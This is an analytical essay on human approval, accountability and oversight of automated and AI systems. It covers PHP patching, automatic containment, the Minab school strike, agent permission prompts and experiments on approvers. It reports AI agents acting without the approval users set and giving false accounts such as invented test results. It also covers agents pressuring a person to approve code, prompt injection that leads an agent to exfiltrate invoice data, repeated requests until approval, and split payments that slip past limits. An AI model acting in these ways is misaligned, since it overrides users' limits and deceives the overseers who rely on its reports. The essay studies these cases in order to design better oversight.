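PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and in October 2026 the danger was that people would act too slowly on its security flaws. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team used AI to help turn two flaws into working attacks. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it told the public.

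The decision to wait and keep the flaws secret was reasonable while attackers did not know about them. In the model's terms, *t* was months long but *r* was close to zero. Then the flaws' identification numbers leaked, and the project brought the release forward to 21 October. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the Foundation attributed months of delay in handling one flaw partly to deciding by consensus and partly to a shortage of specialists. A consensus rule gives every participant something close to a veto, so the slowest one can hold up a decision. The Foundation said it would change how it makes security decisions.

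Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches were released, and Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release. A website whose owner waited for a monthly change board would have been exposed for weeks.

Approval was only one cause of delay. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had been installed. An up-to-date list of their own software would have saved them much more time than removing the approval step.

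Some owners put their websites into maintenance mode until they could install the fix. This form of containment was easy to reverse and allowed time to test the patch. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) also includes advice on temporary settings that might reduce the risk, along with a PHP developer's warning that only the patch would really work.

Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes the attack as ravaging servers, but Whittaker, writing five days earlier, found no initial wave of mass hacks, although many servers remained unpatched. The milder account seems more likely, since Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. Even so, limited damage would not prove that the hurry was unnecessary. The biggest hosts had installed the fix early, and Whittaker notes that the flaws were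 difficult to exploit.

### Should software contain attacks automatically?

Supporters of automatic containment point out that for decades firewalls have blocked traffic without human approval. Slankamenac argues that early detection achieves little if the response waits for one person's approval. When the evidence is clear, Slankamenac would let software isolate a single laptop or block a known malicious website within seconds. Analysts could then spend their time setting the rules and deciding the cases with serious consequences.

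Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept one or two wrong containments in every hundred, which staff would reverse by hand. By the model's figures, that standard is very cautious for laptops, where automatic action would be worthwhile even if most alerts were false, but barely strict enough for the hospital server.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin goes further, arguing that cyber defence loses its speed advantage as soon as it requires human approval. That is true when an attack spreads in seconds, but speed has little value if the software is about to shut down the wrong server. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from the Black Hat security conference, suggests that human approval is not always advisable when companies deploy thousands of agents.

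The most serious objection is that attackers can influence the software's decision. A defensive agent reads emails, logs and web pages, and an attacker may have written some of them. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital's records system could try to plant evidence that makes the hospital's software disconnect it. The value of *p* that the team measured on past alerts would then be useless, because the attacker caused this alert. A human reviewer can be fooled too, but if the action needs approval, the attacker has to deceive both the software and the reviewer.

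Automation can also repeat a mistake across many computers at once. An analyst who misreads an alert isolates one computer, but a faulty detection rule could isolate 5,000 within a minute. The cost may be far more than 5,000 times $2,000 if a whole hospital can no longer work. A team can reduce this risk by letting the software isolate, for example, five computers an hour and requiring approval for any more. But a real attack that spreads quickly would reach the same limit, so someone with the authority to raise it has to be available at all hours.

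## Whether approval makes someone accountable

When a security team waits for a person before isolating a server, it gains a chance to avoid a mistake and a name to put in the log. The accountability argument rests on that name, so it could justify an approval gate even where waiting does more harm than good. The argument runs as follows:

1. When a serious decision harms someone, somebody must answer for it.
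2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. A person who knowingly approves an action can answer for it.
4. Therefore, a person should approve every action that could do serious harm.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody else could answer for the harm. A hospital's director or its software supplier might be able to answer for it.

### Four meanings of "accountable"

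Suppose the analyst at the hospital approves the isolation of a server because of a false alert. A ward loses access to its records, and a patient gets the wrong drug. The patient's family may want four different things:

| What the family wants | What it takes | Who might provide it |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Someone who knows the reasons for the decision | The analyst, with the help of the log |
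| Someone to blame | A person who knew enough and could have chosen differently | The analyst, or the manager who set the deadline |
| Compensation | Money and a legal duty to pay | The hospital or its insurer |
| Correction | The power to change the system | The head of IT |

An approval gate helps most with explanation. It adds little to compensation, because a court can order the hospital to pay regardless of who clicked the button. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some legal duties to pay require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The gate also does little for correction, since the analyst probably can't rewrite the rule that produced the false alert. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether approval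 gives the family someone who can explain the decision and fairly be blamed for it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. Operators of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, so they accept responsibility when they switch it on, and the manufacturer is responsible only for defects.

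This arrangement fails if the machine keeps learning while in use. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. Nobody in the building chose the delay, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the system had adjusted its own settings since the sale.

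Human approval is meant to ensure that someone understands a machine's decision and chooses whether to allow it before it can cause harm. Matthias rejects this remedy in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software is meant for places that have no expert. Matthias writes that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine.

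That objection holds for a remote clinic but not in general. A pathologist might check 50 diagnoses in the time it takes to make ten, and a company about to release a model has plenty of executives to ask. Matthias makes a stronger point about machines that have better information than their operators or work too fast for them, such as a system that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. A person could approve each of its decisions but could not tell whether they were right.

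Matthias also gives a reason to doubt that somebody must answer for every harm. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. Governments could treat some harms from AI the same way and compensate the victims through taxes or insurance, but the victims would get no explanation and have nobody to blame.

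Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a way to narrow the gap. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, and by the same reasoning a company that uses an unpredictable machine can be responsible for that choice. Knowing the odds can be enough, since patients hold surgeons responsible for deciding to operate even though surgeons know only the odds. Matthias would probably object that a figure such as "97% of lifts run close to their best" does not rule out an error in a particular case, but requiring that much certainty is too strict. The coin comparison is weaker when nobody has measured the machine's odds, although the company still chose to use it without measuring them.

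### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it. One, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. They give the example of an image classifier that fails this condition because it learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

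The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

An approval gate guarantees neither condition. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. A gate isn't always necessary either, because a person can control an outcome from a distance and in advance. A commander who fully understood a weapon's limits, and used it only within them, could control it without approving each attack. The theory challenges both the premise that an approver can answer for an action and the conclusion that every serious action needs one. The theory does not show that such commanders exist, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders in 2018 were trained well enough to do this.

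They also describe how knowledge of a weapon and a sense of responsibility for its use can end up with different people, even when everyone is careful. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commander will decide when it is safe to use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Adding another approver would help only if that person had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

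### Blame without control

Approval can also make people blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. After an accident, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall from which they never recovered. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, which were serious. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up on this model and had begun to replace them. This plane still had the old ones.

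In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the vehicle's original automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

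These pilots and this driver were supervising a system, not approving each of its actions. An approval gate could make the problem worse by adding a record of consent. Elish cites a 2015 proposal by Tesla for drivers to "sign off" on each lane change by using the turn signal. After a collision, the company could point to the driver's signal, even if the car's sensors had missed the other vehicle.

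Elish studied only a few accidents, so the article shows that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer. The technician had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public.

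*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policies and found the same shift of blame in government. Leaders can promote software as more accurate than people and then, when it fails, blame the people who were supposed to check it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigation, and the chief said the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, yet the department had chosen to use it.

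Green argues that even reliable human oversight would make leaders less accountable. This claim is harder to accept, because blaming one person doesn't make another less to blame. A detective who skips a basic check and a chief who adopts a bad system can both be fully at fault. The Detroit case does show, however, that punishment tends to fall on the person closest to the error, regardless of who else deserves it.

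Green would keep approval but move it to an earlier decision. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. In Detroit, the chief would have had to defend the 96% error rate under such a rule before anyone was arrested, but the detective would still have had to decide what to do with a particular match without guidance from the rule.

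### When a signature carries responsibility

Matthias's two requirements, knowledge and free choice, lead to four conditions for fairly blaming an approver:

- **Knowledge:** the approver understands what the action will do, how reliable the system is, and that others will hold the approver responsible.
- **Time:** the approver can examine the evidence before the deadline.
- **Authority:** the action stops if the approver says no.
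- **No penalty:** the approver can refuse without risking a job or a bonus.

*Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the attorney Arthur Sidney, similarly says that reviewers may lack information, expertise, time and institutional support. The legal tests of meaningful involvement include some of the same factors, but they determine whether a decision counts as human, not whether the reviewer deserves blame.

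The more pressure someone is under to approve, the less accountable they are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a philosophers' example in which a captain orders a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. Responsibility for the death traces back to the captain. Pressure at work is milder and excuses less. An employee who approves a risky deletion to avoid an awkward conversation is still to blame, but one whose manager fires people for approving slowly has a much better excuse.

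Suppose an employee must answer 2,400 requests from agents a day, at 12 seconds each, and one approval deletes the order history of 3,000 customers. The employee had the authority to refuse but not the time to find out what the request would do. Most of the blame belongs to the manager who set the workload. The employee may deserve some of it, because people who operate a system have a duty to check whether it lets them do their job properly. If the employee had warned the manager that 12 seconds was too short and the manager had done nothing, almost all the blame would belong to the manager.

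An executive who signs every release form without reading it also lacks knowledge, but by choice, having had days to read the form. Drunk drivers are responsible for the crashes they cause, even if they were too drunk to steer, because they chose to drink. Signing similarly makes the executive blameworthy, even though the signature was worthless as a check. The rushed employee, whose signature was equally worthless, is much less responsible.

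A release committee does better on most of the conditions. Suppose five executives have two weeks to study a new model's test results and can stop its release. They may lose bonuses if they delay, but this is a weak excuse for people with so much power. If they knew the tests were inconclusive and released the model anyway, they accepted the risk, so the uncertainty doesn't excuse them either.

Committee members can avoid responsibility by pointing to one another. One may say that a colleague understood the cybersecurity tests better, and another may claim to have argued for a delay. The gap between programmers and commanders can also reappear. The staff who ran the tests know how little a pass proves but leave the decision to the committee, which accepts responsibility for it but treats a pass as proof of safety. A company can reduce both problems by requiring the testers to state the limits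 of their tests, recording each member's vote and reasons, and having one named person sign for the decision.

### Responsibility for the whole process

Some financial regulators think accountability should not rest on approval of individual outputs. In 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned the use of such approval for generative AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, published by Risk.net, reports that they think firms should make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before they used AI. This view challenges the argument's unstated assumption, because the person responsible for the process can answer for the harm even if nobody approved the particular act.

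Suppose a bank uses AI to write 10,000 customer letters a day. It could appoint a process owner instead of having reviewers approve every letter. The owner would test the system, have staff read a sample of letters closely, track complaints and switch the system off if errors rose. The owner could also correct the cause of an error, which a reviewer usually can't.

British banks already have process owners who can face personal consequences. The banks must name a senior manager for each important area, and regulators can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer more than £80,000 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts five years earlier.

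But process ownership can leave nobody answerable for a single act. If 0.2% of the bank's letters contain a serious error, 20 customers a day receive one. Suppose the bank wrongly tells one of them, a widow, to repay £4,000. The owner can show that the error rate was low and that the bank took every reasonable step. The widow can get an apology and her money back, but nobody decided to send her that letter, so nobody can give her a reason for it or be blamed for it.

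Defenders of process ownership can reply that the owner did decide that 20 bad letters a day were acceptable. That is a good answer when the bank can correct the error, but a much less satisfying one when someone loses their liberty or life, because the victim's family will want to know why it happened to this person. For actions that serious, an organisation needs both an owner who answers for the system, the staffing and the deadlines, and an approver who answers for the particular decision. When the owner gives the approver too little time or information, the approver's share of the blame should pass to the owner.

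### The strike on a school in Minab

A case from the war in Iran shows that having a human decision-maker can do little to settle who is accountable. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The American military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

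The fullest account of AI's role comes from Bloomberg, which cited people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of that account, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, recommended it as a target. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

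Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Its denial and Bloomberg's account could both be true, because software can work as designed on an outdated record and people can then trust the result too much.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that this use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Amodei also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His claim about human decisions describes the general arrangement, so it is consistent with his not knowing Claude's role in this particular strike. Retired general David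 Petraeus also believes that a person made the final call, but that was his own assessment, not an official finding.

Even if both men are right about the human decision, the person who made it is not necessarily to blame. An approver who saw only a record that described the school as a military site lacked the most important fact, while one who had reason to doubt the record and time to check it would be much more to blame. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people presumably shared that work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Those who set the pace, cut the staff who could have caught the mistake, or failed to update the record might also be responsible.

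The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and, as The Yeshiva World reports, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. But the military has not publicly explained the decision to strike or named anyone who must answer for it.

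## What approvers are shown and what their approval covers

Approvers can fairly be held responsible only for what they knew, and most of what they know about an action comes from the approval request. Requests from AI agents are the easiest to study because they are numerous and take a standard form. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products ask users to approve individual actions while the agent works.

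### An approval request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check that a recent change has not broken anything. Anthropic's documentation explains what happens in the agent's manual mode:

1. The agent proposes a command, `npm test`, which runs the project's tests.
2. The software compares the command with the user's rules. It looks first for a rule that forbids the command, then for one that requires a question, then for one that allows it, and it follows the first match.
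3. If a rule requires a question, or no rule applies, a prompt appears. It contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?"
4. The programmer chooses "yes", "no", "yes" with no more questions about similar commands, or "yes" with a switch to automatic review.
5. If the answer is yes, the software runs the command.

At every step, what happens can differ from what the programmer approved. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's files currently define as its tests, and the agent may have edited those files a minute earlier.

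The rules match only the text of a command, so a rule against `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, misses the same command written with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that commands can reach. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines the same two layers, with a sandbox that limits what the agent can do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask for approval.

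Sometimes no prompt appears when the user expects one. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking and later said it had inferred permission from their instructions. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would expect to be asked. ChatGPT asked before every action that its permission settings covered, but those settings did not apply to its agent mode, which controls a remote browser and opened Gmail without asking.

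The programmer's answer can also cover more than they intended. Choosing "don't ask again" permits later commands that begin with `npm test`, including in future sessions on the same project. Claude Code lets users attach a comment to an answer, but the agent receives a comment attached to "yes" only after the command has run. A programmer who writes "yes, but leave the customer database alone" has therefore approved the whole command without that condition.

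Finally, the action can change between approval and execution. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited the tools developers use to build agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test for this fault, three prevented such changes, one prevented some of them, and four let another person or program alter an action after the user had approved it.

### Prompts that show commands but not effects

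Even when the prompt appears and the right command runs, the approver may be unable to tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing any effect.

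Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems.

In one of the study's examples, Codex was told to replace the word "hello" in a file. Its approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched the file for both the old and new words. The file's name and the text before and after would have been enough to show the effect. A short command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can be just as hard to judge, because it runs whatever code the script contains.

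The study can't show how often approval fails, because people who lose their files are more likely to post a report than people whose prompts worked. But it suggests that better wording would solve only part of the problem. Clearer prompts could have helped directly in at most 31 of the 105 cases, because nobody was reading prompts in the others. They might also have helped indirectly by giving users less reason to turn prompts off.

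Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets people review the effects of an AI agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It keeps the agent's changes in a separate area and, at the end of the task, shows the user which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. This is still prior approval, because the real files don't change until the user accepts.

The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes in the other three for the user to reject. This works only for changes to files. YoloFS can't take back a payment or an email. It also can't undo the theft of a password, so it has to ask before an agent opens sensitive files.

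### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An approval prompt can describe the next step accurately and still omit what makes it forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send the auditor files, and the filename looks harmless, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

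The researchers designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make that history visible. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action the software will carry out. It then states the combined effect in plain words, in this case that the attachment came from the raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. Each claim links to the recorded events behind it, and the screen shows where evidence is missing. The screen doesn't label the action a violation and leaves that judgment to the user.

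The software traces a file's history by treating each new file as if it contains something from every file the agent used to make it. This keeps sensitive material from being left out of the record, but it can cause a false alarm if the agent read a sensitive file and copied nothing from it.

Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so any difference in results between them should come from how the facts were arranged.

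| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the log, and by another 8.3 between the log and the ledger. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the type of task, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true difference, ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The ledger probably helps, but with only 20 people using each screen, it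 might still make no difference or slightly increase unsafe approvals.

When a violation depended on a chain of steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whichever screen they saw, so a one-sentence summary may be too short for complicated cases. Real approvers would also see far fewer unsafe requests than the volunteers did, which could make them less attentive.

Better information also takes longer to read. If every request took the median time, an approver with 2,400 requests a day would need 22 hours to answer them with the ledger and 11 hours with the short description.

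The software behind the ledger can also block actions by itself. In a test with scripted scenarios and two small AI models, it identified 107 of 120 violations. When it blocked every action it judged to be a violation or could not assess, the number of malicious runs in which one model did something unsafe fell from 52 of 120 to 6. The same model completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

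### Tying approval to the exact effect

An approval is safest when it is valid for only one exact action, a property called effect binding. European payment rules already require something similar for online payments, where the code a customer enters to confirm a payment must work only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the agent sends each proposed action to a gateway, a separate computer that the agent cannot control. The gateway writes a full description of the action, including the tool, the amount and every recipient, and displays it on the user's phone. It also computes a digital fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. If the user approves, the phone signs the fingerprint, and the gateway carries out the stored action once. If the agent later submits different details, the fingerprints don't match and the gateway does not act.

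Binding ensures that the system does what the user approved, but the user also needs an accurate description of the action. The gateway therefore writes the approval card itself, which is called trusted display. Suppose an agent under an attacker's control asks to email a report to the user's boss and secretly copy in an outsider. The agent's description mentions only the boss, while the gateway's card lists both recipients. The researchers showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all of them approved the agent's version and refused the card.

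The models caught 30% of all the attacks in that test when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text in the messages.

No people took part in these experiments, so the figures don't show how well a human approver would do. One simulation suggests that a trusted card could fail if people believe the agent. When the card included the agent's explanation, marked as untrusted, 54% of attacks succeeded against a simulated approver who relied on that explanation, the same as without a trusted card. Removing the explanation cut the success rate to 5%.

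Effect binding and trusted display leave several harms untouched:

- The user may approve a harmful action that the card describes truthfully.
- An agent can keep sending requests until the user approves one. This worked in 45% to 60% of simulated attempts, even with limits on the number of requests.
- Approval fatigue can make users stop reading the cards, however accurate they are.
- The gateway asks nothing about actions that its rules already allow.

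### A payment in ten parts

Splitting a payment can defeat effect binding because each part does what it appears to do. Suppose a company lets an agent pay up to $1,000 without asking, and a finance manager must approve anything larger. A fraudster uses a forged invoice to trick the agent into sending them $9,000 in ten payments of $900.

If approval applies to individual actions, the manager sees no prompt because each of the ten payments is below the limit. The company could require approval for every payment, but the manager would see ten separate requests for $900. If they arrived among dozens of others over an afternoon, the manager might approve all ten without noticing the total. Binding would ensure only that each $900 went to the account on the card.

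The manager could instead approve a plan before the agent starts. "Pay this supplier $9,000 in ten instalments" would show the total and give the manager a reason to check the invoice. "Pay outstanding invoices" would omit the total and cover any invoice the agent later found in its inbox. A useful plan needs a named payee, a maximum total and an end date, and software has to stop any payment outside those limits.

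Under approval by total effect, the software adds up the payments. The first $900 goes through, but the second would bring the total to $1,800, so the software shows the manager that total and asks for approval. If the manager refuses, the company loses $900 instead of $9,000. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, splitting a payment always worked when the gateway had no limit on the total and never worked when it had one.

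The protection depends on which payments the software adds together. A daily total would miss one payment a day for ten days, and a separate total for each payee would miss payments to ten accounts under different names. A monthly total for all payees would catch both but would also interrupt ordinary business once the agent had spent $1,000.

### How software practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. About three quarters said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.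 People tend to overstate their diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably below 48%.

Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Read-only access protects files from damage, but it can still expose secrets, and a leak can't be undone. Of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 17% involved leaked secrets. Most respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but a request to read a folder may not show that the folder contains a password.

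Respondents also cared about whether an action fitted the task, which a permission may not capture. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others. The agent had permission for those edits, but the interviewee had not asked for them. Asking for approval when the agent acts does not always prevent out-of-scope actions. Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that people using standing rules had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

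A refusal can be just as ambiguous. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to reject either a single action, such as reading a password file, or any approach that needs the password.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

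In the same survey, 63% of respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed, and 58% wanted a lasting record of what agents had done. Findings by Zhong and colleagues support these doubts. In the cases where they could establish how the agent reacted to the harm, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. If an agent does not recognise the harm it has caused, it cannot warn the approver about it.

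An agent's training can also give it a reason to mislead. OpenAI points out that an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval gate as another obstacle. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing improperly pressured a real person to approve their code.

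Approvers need a record that the agent cannot alter, showing the commands it ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent. Violations are easier to miss when the record is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues' software found 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 after they removed part of the record. People may also trust a confident summary too readily, and the researchers have yet to test whether approvers notice when a summary is wrong.

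An executive deciding whether to release a model has a similar problem if all the evidence comes from the team that built it. An assessor who runs separate tests and keeps the results can give the executive a way to check the team's account.

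## How often approvers catch a dangerous action

The earlier model of the downsides of waiting assumed a reviewer who would catch 80% of wrong actions. In a 2026 Anthropic test, people approving a coding agent's commands caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Approvers in other experiments did much better, and radiologists who disagree with an AI tool are usually right. The catch rate depends heavily on what approvers are judging and how often something is wrong.

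### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, on the same commands.

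| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated reviewer would therefore have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points, and someone would have had to answer every prompt.

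The testers were also a poor backup for the software. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, but would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to catch those as any others. The commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts before seeing the command may have been clicking faster from the start.

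Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making the automated reviewer the default for most individual users and small teams. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful.

The experiment also provides no data on false blocks. A tester who refused every prompt would have had a perfect catch rate without getting any work done. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of people who use AI should measure both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocks something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, but doesn't report how many of those blocks are mistakes.

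Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automated reviewer. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

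In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests make people careless but points out that the automated reviewer missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if they review those few changes much more carefully than the testers read routine prompts.

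### What approval rates can show

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether approvers catch dangerous actions, because most requests are safe. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. Anthropic may be right, but careful approvers could have the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A careful approver rejects those 10 and another 20 that seem unnecessary. A careless approver rejects 30 at random, which on average stops fewer than one of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests. Researchers can tell them apart by planting commands they know are dangerous and checking which ones each approver rejects.

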